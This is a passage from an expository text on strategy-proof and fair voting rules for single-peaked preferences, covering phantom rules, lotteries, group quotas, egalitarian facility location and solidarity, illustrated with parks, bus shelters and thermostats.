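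The theorem fails if any condition is relaxed. If the rule must match the average only when every voter is at 0 or 1, a group can place its n−1 phantoms at random on the scale. Aziz and colleagues call this rule Random Phantom. For the three residents, it returns 0.1 and 0.9 with probability 0.01 each, and otherwise returns 0.2 or a point between the peaks. But its outcome again depends on where the scale ends. If truthfulness only requires that no voter can reduce their expected distance from the outcome by lying, the earlier mixture of the average and a random peak also qualifies, provided it uses the average with probability at most 1/2. They call this mixture AverageOrRandomRank.

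### Before the draw and after it

Random Rank satisfies strong proportional fairness in expectation, so before the draw it protects groups with similar peaks as well as groups with identical ones. The draw then selects one resident's peak, so the outcome itself may not be fair. The table compares the rules for the residents at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, assuming honest reports.

| Rule | Mean outcome | Expected distance from each resident | Chance of 0.2 or less |
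|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.20 | 0.10, 0, 0.70 | 1 |
| Uniform phantom | 0.33 | 0.23, 0.13, 0.57 | 0 |
| Random Phantom | 0.37 | 0.27, 0.17, 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Random Rank | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.27, 0.50 | 0.67 |
| AverageOrRandomRank | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.23, 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0 |

The resident at 0.9 has a lower expected distance from the park under Random Rank than under the uniform phantom rule. Comparing expected distances treats a certain distance of 0.5 as no better than an even chance of 0 or 1. If large distances are disproportionately bad, squared distance is the better measure. This resident's expected loss is then 0.38 under Random Rank and 0.32 under the uniform phantom rule, so the lottery is worse even for the person it seemed to help. Most people would probably not want a single random draw to decide where a town puts its park.

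A majority would also object, since the residents at 0.1 and 0.2 both prefer the median to the lottery. Aziz (2015), in *Condorcet's Paradox and the Median Voter Theorem for Randomized Social Choice*, proves that a version of Black's theorem holds for single-peaked preferences when lotteries are allowed, so the majority argument still applies.

The case for a lottery is stronger when voters disagree about only a small part of the scale. If the residents want 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the uniform phantom rule always returns 0.3, so the two who agree always give way. Random Rank returns 0.1 two times in three and 0.3 otherwise, so the pair lose nothing by switching to it. Repeating the vote also makes the lottery more like sharing than gambling. If the town votes every year and nobody's peak changes, each resident can expect to get their favourite, on average, at least one year in three.

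Dividing a budget requires no draw if the probability of each option is read as the fraction of the budget it receives, as Sreedurga (2024) does in *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting*. Suppose a town has money for shelters at the stops along a bus route, and residents prefer spending at stops nearer their own. Random dictatorship lets each of the n residents direct 1/n of the money to their favourite stop. Strategy-proofness means that, for every k, an honest ballot sends at least as much money to a resident's k favourite stops as any other ballot would. Nobody loses a draw, so the objection about fairness after the draw no longer applies, although the objection about compromise remains. *Characterization of Group-Fair Social Choice Rules under Single-Peaked Preferences* (2022) builds on both descriptions of random rules, as fixed ballots and as mixtures,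 to guarantee shares to groups such as districts.

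## Guaranteed shares for groups

Unanimous fair share protects any group of voters who agree with one another. A town may also want to guarantee shares to groups defined before the vote, such as districts or age bands, whose members may disagree. It may even want to guarantee some groups more than their numbers would justify, as governments do when they reserve funds for disadvantaged citizens. *Individual-Fair and Group-Fair Social Choice Rules under Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sreedurga, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2023) describes all the unanimous and strategy-proof rules that provide such guarantees when there are finitely many options on a line. These rules return lotteries over the options, which a town can also treat as divisions of a budget.

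### The objection to random dictatorship

Earlier work on lotteries used a demanding condition for groups. For any s of the n voters, their favourite options must together receive a probability of at least s/n. When nobody is indifferent between options, only random dictatorship with equal chances meets this condition, because an option that is the favourite of k voters must receive at least k/n, and these minimums add up to 1.

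Sreedurga argues against this rule with an example of five voters and ten options, numbered 1 to 10 along the line. The table shows how the voters rank the first three options and the probability random dictatorship gives each.

| Option | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Voters 4 and 5 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10th | 10th | 1st | 40% |
| 2 | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 20% |
| 3 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 40% |

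Option 1 has a 40% chance of winning, although three of the five voters rank it last. (The thesis gives the number as two, but the preferences it lists make it three.) Option 2 has only a 20% chance, although everyone ranks it first or second. If option 2 were certain to win, voters 1 and 2 would get their second choice instead of an average rank of 4.8 under the lottery, and voter 3 would get their first choice instead of an average rank of 5. Voters 4 and 5 would get their second choice, which is also their average rank under the lottery.

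The example is a good argument for compromise, but it doesn't show that a rule needs to take groups into account. The five peaks are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the ordinary median already picks option 2 with certainty. Sreedurga puts voters 1, 2 and 3 in one group, represented by options 2 and 3, and voters 4 and 5 in another, represented by options 1, 2 and 3. Any lottery between options 2 and 3 always picks an option that represents both groups. So does a rule that picks option 3 with certainty, even though voters 4 and 5 prefer option 2 to option 3. The value of a guarantee to a group therefore depends on which options count as representing it.

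Sreedurga's other complaint is that random dictatorship entitles every voter to exactly 1/n, so a town can't reserve more for a poorer district, but this is true only if all voters have the same chance of being drawn. A town could give the poorer district's voters a higher chance, and the rule would still be strategy-proof.

### Equality within groups, quotas between them

Sreedurga and colleagues require equal treatment within each group. A rule is group-wise anonymous if the outcome stays the same whenever members of a group swap ballots among themselves. This is ordinary anonymity if all voters form a single group, and it places no restriction on the rule if every voter is a group of one. The rule that gave a landowner extra power over the size of a park is group-wise anonymous if the owner is one group and the two neighbours are the other.

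*Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024) also requires anonymity only within groups, but for a different reason. Some voters in its model have single-peaked preferences, and others have single-dipped preferences, with one worst point and satisfaction that grows in either direction from it, as people might feel about the site of a landfill. Swapping ballots between the two groups would give voters preferences that the model doesn't allow them to have.

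To promise something to a whole group, the organiser of the vote chooses three things:

- the number of options that will represent the group
- a method for picking these options from the members' ballots
- a quota η between 0 and 1, which is the probability reserved for the representatives.

The representatives must be neighbours on the line, and at least one of them must lie between the group's lowest and highest peaks or at one of those peaks. One method starts the stretch of representatives at the group's lowest peak, or at its second-lowest, and so on. Another looks for the stretch that contains the peaks of the most members. (If a stretch would run past the end of the line, the organiser has to move it back.)

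At least one of the suggested methods for picking representatives is not efficient, although Sreedurga states that they all are. A method is efficient if no other stretch would give one member a better best option without giving another a worse one. Suppose two members have their peaks at 1 and 5, and the method picks a stretch of two options starting at the higher peak. The representatives are then 5 and 6. Choosing 4 and 5 instead would give the member at 1 a better option, and the member at 5 would still have their favourite.

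The weak guarantee requires each group's representatives to together receive at least the group's quota. The strong guarantee requires at least one representative of each group to receive the whole quota by itself. Each guarantee must hold for every possible set of ballots.

The difference between the weak and strong guarantees matters most when a town is dividing money. Suppose a district has a quota of 0.4 and four bus stops represent it. Under the weak guarantee, each stop might receive 0.1 of the budget, which may be too little to build a shelter anywhere. Under the strong guarantee, one stop receives at least 0.4. The difference is smaller if the town draws a single winner by lottery, because some representative has at least a 0.4 chance of winning under either guarantee.

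### One ballot for each combination of numbers

A fixed-ballot rule needs a ballot for every set of voters. If the members of each group are interchangeable, the ballot depends only on how many voters from each group are in the set. Sreedurga and colleagues call such a rule a group version of the fixed-ballot rule, and they prove that these are the only random rules that are unanimous, strategy-proof and group-wise anonymous.

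Sreedurga gives an example with three options and two groups, one with a single voter and the other with three. Suppose the groups are the north and south districts of a town and the options are three bus stops in a row. Each line of the table shows the division of the budget in one ballot, where the stated numbers of voters want stop 1 and everyone else wants stop 3.

| North voters at stop 1 | South voters at stop 1 | Stop 1 | Stop 2 | Stop 3 |
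|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For other peaks, the rule applies the table one stop at a time. Suppose the north voter has a peak at stop 1 and the south voters have peaks at stops 2, 3 and 3. Only the north voter has a peak at stop 1, so the rule uses the ballot for (1, 0), and stop 1 receives 0.4. One voter from each district has a peak at stop 2 or earlier, so the rule then uses the ballot for (1, 1), and stops 1 and 2 together receive 0.5. Stop 2 therefore receives 0.1 and stop 3 receives the remaining 0.5.

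To prove that there are no other rules, Sreedurga starts from the earlier theorem that every unanimous and strategy-proof random rule is a fixed-ballot rule. When one set of voters reports the lowest option and everyone else reports the highest, such a rule returns that set's ballot, which is a lottery. If two sets have the same number of members from each group, these situations differ only by a swap of reports within groups. A group-wise anonymous rule must then return the same lottery in both, so the two sets have the same ballot. Conversely, if a set's ballot depends only on its number of members from each group, the outcome doesn't change when members of a group swap reports.

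The example needs 8 ballots, whereas four voters without groups would need 16. The reduction grows with the size of the groups. With 100 voters in five districts of 20, the number of ballots is 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ without groups.

Min-max rules also have a group version. Write c for a list of numbers, one for each group, and a(c) for the outcome when those numbers of voters report the lowest option and the others report the highest. The outcome is

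min over all lists c of max{a(c), t(c)},

where t(c) is the point by which every group has at least as many peaks as c lists for it. Increasing any number in c never raises a(c). For the landowner and the two neighbours, there are six parameters instead of eight.

Sreedurga proves that every group fixed-ballot rule is a lottery over group min-max rules, using a theorem about the largest flow that a network can carry. A shorter proof draws a number u between 0 and 1 and takes, on each ballot, the earliest stop at which the running total reaches u. If u is 0.45, the ballot for (1, 0) gives stop 2, because its running totals are 0.4, 0.5 and 1. The ballots with no north voter at stop 1 all give stop 3, and the remaining three give stop 1. Adding voters to the low end never lowers a running total, so it never leads to a later stop, and the chosen stops are therefore valid parameters for a group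 min-max rule. Averaged over all values of u, these rules reproduce the ballots.

### What each guarantee adds

A quota adds conditions on the ballots. Suppose the options from x to y represent a group. Let c be the numbers of voters, group by group, whose peaks lie below x, and d the numbers whose peaks lie at y or below. Write P(c, x) for the probability that the ballot for c gives to option x and everything below it. The weak guarantee then says that

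P(d, y) − P(c, x−1) ≥ η

for every group and for every c and d that can occur with that stretch of representatives. The left side is the probability that the outcome is at y or below, minus the probability that it is below x. The strong guarantee applies the same subtraction to the representatives one by one and requires at least one of the results to reach η.

For a lottery over group min-max rules, the weak guarantee requires a total weight of at least η on the rules for which a(c) is at x or above and a(d) is at y or below. For these numbers of voters, those rules choose an outcome between x and y, because the voters below x can't bring the outcome below a(c) and the voters at y or below can keep it from going above a(d). The strong guarantee requires a large enough weight on rules that all choose the same representative.

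Sreedurga uses the bus-stop ballots to illustrate the strong guarantee. The north has one representative and a quota of 1/3, and the south has two representatives and a quota of 2/5. For the peaks worked out earlier, the rule meets both requirements. Stop 1 represents the north and receives 0.4. Stops 2 and 3 represent the south, and stop 3 receives 0.5.

The inequality shows that the rule fails its guarantee for other ballots. If all three south voters want stop 1 and the north voter wants stop 3, then stops 1 and 2 must represent the south. Here c is (0, 0) and d is (0, 3), so the left side is the 0.2 that the ballot for (0, 3) gives to stops 1 and 2. The south receives half its quota of 0.4, while 0.8 of the budget goes to the stop that the north voter wants.

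A much simpler rule would meet both guarantees. It returns the north voter's peak with probability 1/3 and the median peak of the south with probability 2/3. In the last example, stop 1 would receive 2/3 and stop 3 would receive 1/3. The same method works whenever the quotas add up to at most 1 and each group's stretch always contains a peak of fixed rank, such as its median or its lowest. The town draws each group with a probability at least equal to its quota, then returns the drawn group's peak of that rank. The rule is strategy-proof because a voter's ballot matters only if the town draws their group, and then it counts as in an ordinary vote by rank.

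These theorems narrow the choice of rule less than the theorem that singles out the uniform phantom rule does. For a fixed-ballot rule, the left side of the inequality is the probability that the representatives receive, so an organiser can use the theorem to test whether a table of ballots meets the guarantee, but not to decide which table to choose. Sreedurga's 2024 thesis describes a journal version of the research as under review. RePEc's publication profile of Soumyarup Sadhukhan, updated in March 2026, still lists the research only as the 2022 working paper, *Characterization of Group-Fair Social Choice Rules under Single-Peaked Preferences*, with no citations.

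### Groups of one

When each group is a single voter, the natural representatives are that voter's top options. The weak individual guarantee requires voter i's top k options to receive at least η together, and the strong one requires at least one of them to receive at least η by itself. Both k and η may differ between voters. Unlike individual fair share, these guarantees depend on how voters rank the options, not on distances along the line.

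The weak guarantee only needs to be checked when no other voter's peak lies among voter i's top k options, because other peaks there can only raise the left side of the inequality. That still leaves one condition for each combination of a voter, a set of other voters and a stretch of k options, or about 10.5 million conditions per stretch with 20 voters.

Anonymity reduces this to 20. The rule is then a lottery over phantom rules. Each rule's phantoms are listed in order, with the two ends of the line added. For any two neighbouring positions in this order and any stretch of k options, the rules whose interval between the phantoms at those positions touches the stretch must have a total weight of at least η.

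Suppose two housemates share a thermostat with settings of 18, 19.5 and 21 degrees, and each housemate's favourite must receive a probability of at least 1/2. An anonymous rule is a lottery over three phantom rules, one for each position of the single phantom. When one housemate wants 18 and the other wants 21, the outcome is the phantom's position. The phantom must therefore be at 18 or 21 with probability 1/2 each, and never at 19.5. The only anonymous rule that meets the guarantee is an even mix of "choose the lower peak" and "choose the higher peak", which gives the same lottery as tossing a coin to decide whose favourite wins.

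This conclusion doesn't require anonymity. If one housemate wants 18 and the other wants 21, each setting must receive exactly 1/2, regardless of who wants which. In the only other two cases, the housemates agree, and unanimity fixes the outcome.

Suppose instead that the outcome only has to be among each housemate's top two settings. The rule with its phantom at 19.5 meets this requirement with certainty. If the housemates want 18 and 21, they get 19.5, which is the second choice of both. If either wants 19.5, the outcome is 19.5, and if both want the same setting, they get that setting. No other unanimous and strategy-proof rule meets the requirement with certainty, because 19.5 is the only setting in the top two of both a person who wants 18 and a person who wants 21.

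A smaller quota allows rules in between these. If each favourite must have probability at least 1/3, the phantom can be at 19.5 with probability up to 1/3. In general, a quota of η for each favourite leaves the compromise a probability of at most 1−2η. A housemate who finds 19.5 almost as good as their favourite will want a low quota, and one who finds it almost as bad as the opposite extreme will prefer the coin toss. The organiser has to decide for both of them by choosing k and η before either has voted.

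With three voters, the guarantee for favourites no longer forces the group to use random dictatorship. If a third housemate moves in, each favourite must be chosen with probability at least 1/3. One rule that meets this guarantee picks the lowest peak, the highest peak, or the median of the three peaks and two phantoms at 19.5, with probability 1/3 each. If two housemates want 18 and one wants 21, this rule chooses 18, 19.5 and 21 with probability 1/3 each, whereas random dictatorship would choose 18 with probability 2/3. The guarantee leaves room for compromise partly because two housemates who share a favourite are guaranteed no more than either would be alone.

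### Which promises can a town keep together?

Quotas can conflict. If stop 1 alone represents one district and stop 3 alone represents another, both quotas can be met only if they add up to at most 1. When groups have several representatives, their stretches may overlap, and money spent in the overlap counts towards more than one quota.

Suppose there are ten options and each group is represented by at least six neighbouring options. Every group's representatives then include option 5, so a rule can satisfy every group with certainty by choosing option 5 if there are peaks on both sides of it, and otherwise the peak nearest to it. For example, if all the peaks lie above 5, the rule chooses the lowest peak. Each group's representatives include option 5 and some option at or above the group's own lowest peak, so they also include the outcome, which lies between the two. Sreedurga covers this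 case with a lottery that requires the quotas to add up to at most 1, but this requirement is unnecessary because every group can have a quota of 1.

Even with only three representatives each, all the groups can have a quota of 1/3, however many groups there are. Seven districts could each have this quota, for example, although their quotas add up to more than 2. The town draws option 2, 5 or 8 with equal chances and applies the same rule with that option in place of 5. Any three neighbouring options include 2, 5 or 8, so each group's representatives win at least a third of the time. Sreedurga gives a general version of this construction.

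Higher quotas may be impossible. Suppose each group's stretch starts at its lowest peak, and three groups are unanimous, with peaks at 1, 4 and 7. Their representatives are then options 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. These stretches don't overlap, so the three quotas can't add up to more than 1.

In another of Sreedurga's cases, each quota is at most 1/n and each group's stretch always contains some member's peak. Random dictatorship with equal chances meets these guarantees, because every voter's favourite receives at least 1/n. The guarantees therefore don't always exclude this rule, which the five-voter example was meant to discredit. Sreedurga leaves open how to find simple rules for the combinations of quotas that these cases don't cover.

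### Who draws the groups?

In this approach, voters don't choose the groups, the quotas or the representatives. The theorems take these as given and hold whether a quota is fair or arbitrary. They apply equally to a quota for the mayor's political allies and to one for a poorer district, which may be easier to defend.

Even when quotas are proportional to population, the outcome depends on how voters are grouped. Suppose the five voters have peaks 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the town draws a group with probability proportional to its size and returns the group's median peak, or the lower of the two middle peaks if the group has an even number of members. If voters 1, 2 and 3 form one group and voters 4 and 5 the other, option 3 wins with probability 3/5 and option 1 with probability 2/5. If instead voters 1, 4 and 5 form one group and voters 2 and 3 the other, option 1 wins with probability 3/5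 and option 2 with probability 2/5. Option 3 can no longer win, although nobody has changed their ballot.

Research on placing public facilities, which compares the distances that different groups must travel, also has to take the groups as given. Here, however, the rule itself treats groups differently, which can give voters a reason to misstate their group. In the town with two districts, the single voter in the north decides the outcome a third of the time, while no voter in the south can be sure of ever deciding it. Strategy-proofness ensures only that nobody gains by misreporting preferences, so a town using such a rule would also have to check where its voters live.

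## Protecting the worst-off voter or group

Instead of using quotas, a town that worries about neglected residents could choose the outcome that minimises the largest distance from any voter's peak. This egalitarian aim competes with the utilitarian aim of minimising the total distance, which the median achieves. The right aim depends on what is being decided. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) suggests minimising the total distance when a town places a library on its road network, and the largest distance when it places a fire station.

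### The midpoint

The egalitarian outcome is the midpoint between the lowest and highest peaks. For the residents at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 it is 0.5, which is 0.4 from both outer residents. Any other outcome is further from one of them. In general, if the outer peaks are L apart and the outcome is a distance e from the midpoint, the farthest peak is L/2 + e from the outcome.

The midpoint rule is not strategy-proof. If the resident at 0.1 reports 0, the midpoint moves to 0.45, which is 0.05 closer to what this resident wants. The resident at 0.2 could gain the same way, and the resident at 0.9 could raise the outcome to 0.55 by reporting 1.

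Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, point out that payments would solve the problem. Each voter would pay an amount equal to the distance their report moves the midpoint. Without the resident at 0.1, the midpoint would be 0.55, so this resident pays 0.05 for an honest report. Reporting 0 brings the outcome 0.05 closer but raises the payment to 0.10, so the resident gains nothing by lying. This assumes that voters value distance and money at a known rate. Charging people for their votes may also be unethical or illegal, so Procaccia and Tennenholtz asked how close a rule can come to the midpoint without payments.

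### How close a strategy-proof rule can come

A rule's ratio is the largest distance from any voter's peak to the rule's outcome, divided by the smallest value any outcome could give for that largest distance, in the worst case over all possible peaks. Every efficient rule has a ratio of at most 2. If the outer peaks are L apart, an efficient rule chooses an outcome between them, so no voter is more than L away, while the best possible outcome leaves the farthest voter L/2 away.

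No deterministic strategy-proof rule has a ratio below 2. Suppose one did, and two voters had peaks at 0 and 1. Let the outcome be y, with y at least 1/2 (the other case is the mirror image). The outcome must be below 1, or the ratio would already be at least 2. Now suppose the second voter's peak is y instead of 1. The optimum is y/2, so a ratio below 2 requires an outcome strictly between 0 and y. But this voter could get y by reporting 1, so the rule is not strategy-proof. The same argument works with additional voters at 1/2.

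A town therefore cannot use the ratio to choose among efficient strategy-proof rules. The median, the lowest peak, the uniform phantom rule and even a dictatorship all have a ratio of exactly 2.

Lotteries can do better, but no strategyproof lottery can guarantee an expected largest distance below 1.5 times the optimum. Suppose two voters have peaks at 1/3 and 2/3. Any outcome's distances from the two peaks add up to at least 1/3, so at least one voter has an expected distance of at least 1/6. Suppose it is the voter at 2/3. If this voter's peak were 1 instead, the midpoint would be 2/3. The outcome's expected distance from 2/3 must still be at least 1/6, or a voter at 2/3 would gain by reporting 1. The largest distance from a peak is now 1/3 plus the outcome's distance from the midpoint, so its expected value is at least 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, which is 1.5 times the optimum of 1/3.

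### The left-right-middle lottery

Procaccia and Tennenholtz also found a rule that reaches 1.5. It picks the lowest peak with probability 1/4, the highest peak with probability 1/4 and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021), a survey, calls it the left-right-middle mechanism. For the three residents, the largest distance is 0.8 if the lottery picks an outer peak and 0.4 if it picks the midpoint. The expected largest distance is therefore 0.6, which is 1.5 times the optimum of 0.4.

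This figure is for the worst-off resident after the draw. Before the draw, each outer resident has an expected distance of 0.4, the same as under the midpoint rule. A coin toss between the lowest and highest peaks also gives every voter an expected distance of L/2, and it is strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense. A town that only cares about expected distances can therefore have both fairness and strategy-proofness. The bound of 1.5 matters to a town that also cares how badly off someone ends up after the draw, for example when placing a fire station.

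The left-right-middle lottery is strategy-proof only for voters who care about expected distance. If the resident at 0.1 reports 0, the lowest possible outcome moves 0.1 away, which adds 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 to the resident's expected distance. The midpoint moves 0.05 closer, which subtracts 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025, so the expected distance stays the same. Reporting a higher number would move both points away.

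The rule fails the stricter test of stochastic dominance. Suppose this resident considers any park up to 0.45 acceptable and anything larger a waste of money. An honest report gives an acceptable park with probability 1/4, while a report of 0 gives one with probability 3/4. If the resident's loss is instead the square of the distance, reporting 0 lowers the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.224. The egalitarian aim is meant to protect people who especially dislike large distances, and they have a reason to lie.

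Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, prove that no lottery over deterministic strategy-proof rules has a ratio below 2. The two-voter case shows why. When we know which voter has the lower peak, a unanimous rule of this kind has one phantom, and the lottery makes its position random. Divide the scale into 100 equal stretches. At least one stretch contains the phantom with probability at most 1/100. If the voters' peaks are at the two ends of that stretch, the rule returns one of the peaks with probability at least 99/100, so the ratio is at least 1.99. Using more stretches brings this bound arbitrarily close to 2. The improvement from 2 to 1.5 therefore depends on the weaker definition of strategy-proofness.

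### Counting the extra distance

A ratio treats small and large disagreements alike. In *Truthful Facility Location with Additive Errors*, Golomb and Tzamos (2017) give the example of colleagues scheduling a meeting. If the best possible time makes somebody wait three hours, doubling that wait is terrible, but five extra minutes are harmless even if the best possible wait is zero. Golomb and Tzamos therefore measure the extra distance, which on a line is the distance e between the outcome and the midpoint.

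This measure does distinguish between the efficient strategy-proof rules. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median and the lowest peak can each be 1/2 from the midpoint. Golomb and Tzamos prove that no deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee a distance below 1/4, and that the phantom-half rule guarantees at most 1/4. Phantom-half places every phantom at 1/2, so it returns 1/2 whenever there are peaks on both sides of 1/2.

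No other phantom rule does as well as placing every phantom at 1/2. If the kth-lowest phantom is at p, and k voters have their peak at p while the rest have theirs at 0, the outcome is p and the midpoint is p/2. The worst-off voters are then p/2 farther from the outcome than from the midpoint, a gap of more than 1/4 if p is above 1/2. The mirror-image case rules out phantoms below 1/2. By the same reasoning, the uniform phantom rule can be up to (1−1/n)/2 from the midpoint, or 1/3 with three voters.

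The left-right-middle lottery has a worst expected extra distance of 1/4, the same as phantom-half, which needs no draw and is strategy-proof for all single-peaked preferences. Golomb and Tzamos reach 1/6 with a more complicated lottery and prove that no random rule can do better, even if it only has to be strategy-proof in expected distance.

### Minimising envy between voters

Envy-freeness is uninformative for a common decision, but the difference between two voters' distances can measure envy. Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and Tang, in *Facility Location with Minimax Envy*, divide this difference by L, so that envy runs from 0 to 1, and prove that the midpoint minimises the largest envy. For the three residents, the largest envy is 0.125 at the midpoint and 0.875 at the median. With two voters, envy is 0 at the midpoint, so the ratio of any positive envy to this minimum would be infinite. They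 too therefore measure a rule's excess over the minimum. Every deterministic strategy-proof rule has the worst possible excess, 1.

On a line without ends, lotteries can come as close to the minimum as one likes by choosing the midpoint with high probability and otherwise a point far outside the voters' range. For the housemates who want 18 and 21 degrees, one such lottery gives 19.5 degrees with probability 0.9, and 6 or 33 degrees with probability 0.05 each. A housemate who exaggerates moves the midpoint closer to their ideal but also moves the extreme temperatures further out, which cancels the gain.

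The expected envy is only 0.1, but each housemate's expected distance is 2.7 degrees, compared with 1.5 if they tossed a coin to choose between their favourites. The rule makes the housemates equal partly by risking a temperature that is too cold or too hot for both. Cai and colleagues show that if the outcome must lie in an interval fixed in advance, the best achievable excess is between 1/3 and 1/2, so much of the advantage disappears.

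### Outliers and numbers

The main objection to the midpoint is that it ignores how many voters want each outcome. If 99 voters want 0 and one wants 1, the midpoint is 0.5. Unanimous fair share requires an outcome within 0.01 of the 99 voters' position, so the midpoint fails it. Phantom-half also returns 0.5, so it fails too, though both rules satisfy individual fair share. Aziz and colleagues cite Gordon Mulligan's 1991 observation that the egalitarian aim is sensitive to extreme locations.

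Egalitarians can reply that the number of voters on each side should not decide the outcome. An outcome of 0.01 leaves one voter 0.99 from their peak, while 0.5 leaves nobody more than 0.5 away. None of the 99 has as strong a complaint against 0.5 as the lone voter has against 0.01. This argument is persuasive for a fire station, because a fast response to 99 houses does not help a distant house that catches fire. It is less persuasive for the park, where an extreme peak may reflect only an extreme taste. The midpoint also ignores every peak between the lowest and the highest. If 98 of the 99 voters moved from 0 to 0.9, the outcome would still be 0.5.

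### The worst-off group

A town can also apply the egalitarian aim to groups. Zhou, Li and Chan (2021), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Group-Fair Facility Location Problems*, study groups fixed in advance by criteria such as age or ethnicity. The town knows who belongs to which group, so voters can misreport only their peaks. One aim is to minimise the largest total distance of any group, and another is to minimise the largest average distance.

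Suppose the residents at 0.1 and 0.2 live in one district and the resident at 0.9 in another. The two districts have equal total distances from the outcome at 0.4, and equal average distances at 0.525. The outcome 0.4 is also the average of the three peaks, as it always is when two groups on opposite sides of the outcome have equal total distances. With 99 voters at 0 in one district and one voter at 1 in another, the total-distance aim gives 0.01, because it depends on the size of each group. The average-distance aim gives 0.5, the same as the midpoint.

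Zhou and colleagues also considered minimising the difference or the ratio between the groups' distances. No deterministic strategy-proof rule has a finite worst-case ratio for these aims. If two one-person groups want 0 and 1, the difference is zero only at 1/2, so a rule with a finite ratio would have to choose the midpoint, and voters could manipulate such a rule. Of 20 equity measures that Michael Marsh and David Schilling collected in 1994, only the largest total distance avoids this problem.

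The ordinary median can do poorly when the aim is to minimize the largest total distance of any group. Suppose ten residents, one from each of ten districts, want 0, and ten more from the first district want 1. Choosing the lower of the two middle peaks gives 0, which leaves the first district with a total distance of 10. At 1, every district's total would be 1.

Zhou and colleagues therefore use the median of the largest group, which has a ratio of 3 for both aims. To see this for total distance, let d be the distance between this median and the best outcome, and g the size of the largest group. Moving from the best outcome to the median adds at most g × d to any group's total. At least half of the largest group lies at the median or beyond it, so that group's total distance from the best outcome is at least g × d/2. The move therefore adds at most twice the optimum, which makes the ratio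 at most 3.

They also apply the left-right-middle lottery to the groups' medians instead of the voters' peaks. The lottery then has a ratio of 2 for average distance. For total distance, the ratio grows with the number of voters, because a small chance of choosing a point away from a large group in the middle can add a lot to the total distance.

Later work closed the gap between 3 and 2 for deterministic rules. Aziz, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-period Mobile Facility Location Problems*, reached 2 for both aims in a single period. Their guarantees are weaker over several periods, when services such as vaccination vehicles can change location. Guo and Zhou (2026), in *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games*, reached 2 with one simple rule that also allows groups to overlap and have different weights.

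For each possible outcome y, their Balanced rule counts the members of each group with peaks at or below y and those with peaks above it, then multiplies each count by the group's weight. It chooses the lowest y at which the largest weighted count from below is at least as large as the largest from above. This is the median if all voters form one group, and the lowest peak if every voter is a separate group of equal weight. Setting each group's weight to 1 divided by its size gives the version for average distance.

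| Rule | Ratio for largest total distance | Ratio for largest average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all voters | grows with the number of groups | 3 |
| Median of the largest group | 3 | 3 |
| Lottery over group medians | grows with the number of voters | 2 |
| Balanced rule | 2 | 2 |
| Lower limit for deterministic rules | 2 | 2 |
| Lower limit for lotteries | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The lower limits come from Procaccia and Tennenholtz's results, since a group may consist of one voter.

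A rule can achieve the best possible ratio and still be unfair. When the aim is to minimise the largest weighted distance of any single voter, Guo and Zhou show that a phantom rule achieves the best possible ratio, 2, even if it counts only the ballots of the group with the highest weight. Zhou and colleagues found something similar for the sum of the largest envy within a group and the largest average distance. The best possible ratio for a deterministic strategy-proof rule is then 4, and choosing the kth-lowest peak achieves it for every k.

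The Balanced rule always returns some voter's peak, so it never gives a compromise between two opposed districts. If 50 voters in one district want 0 and 50 in another want 1, it returns 0, and the second district bears the whole loss. The uniform phantom rule returns 0.5, which is optimal for both aims. With two districts, its ratio for total distance can be far worse than 2, but only when its outcome is close to the best one. For a budget with natural endpoints, this failure is preferable to the Balanced rule's.

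## Solidarity when voters change or join

Solidarity compares two votes, one before and one after somebody changes their mind or joins the group, whereas guarantees for the worst-off voter or group concern a single vote. Suppose the resident who wanted to spend 0.2 of the fund on the park now has a child and wants to spend 0.9. If this changes the amount spent on the park, solidarity requires that the other two residents, who had no part in the change, both gain or both lose.

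Thomson (1999), in *Welfare-domination under preference-replacement*, treats this as one case of a general principle. When part of a group's situation changes, the change should help everyone who deserves neither credit nor blame for it, or hurt all of them. The principle seems to apply when a neighbour changes their mind about a park or a new neighbour moves in.

### Two principles

Replacement-domination applies when one voter's preferences change. Let R and R′ be two lists of preferences that differ only in voter j's entry. The condition requires that either every other voter finds f(R) at least as good as f(R′), or every other voter finds f(R′) at least as good as f(R). Moulin introduced it in 1987 for choices between two projects. Every rule satisfies it when there are only one or two voters, because no two other voters can then disagree about the change.

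Population monotonicity applies to rules that work for groups of different sizes. It requires that when new voters join a group, the original members either all find the new outcome at least as good as the old one or all find it at most as good. Thomson introduced this condition in 1983 for bargaining problems.

Both principles use only each voter's own ranking of the outcomes, so they need no measure of distance. But they are hard to satisfy in a common decision, because moving the outcome from one point to another between two voters' peaks makes one voter better off and the other worse off. The table shows what happens to the three residents' park when one resident's peak changes to 0.9.

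| Rule | Peaks 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | The resident at 0.2 moves to 0.9 | The resident at 0.1 moves to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Uniform phantom | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Midpoint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Lowest peak | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All phantoms at 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

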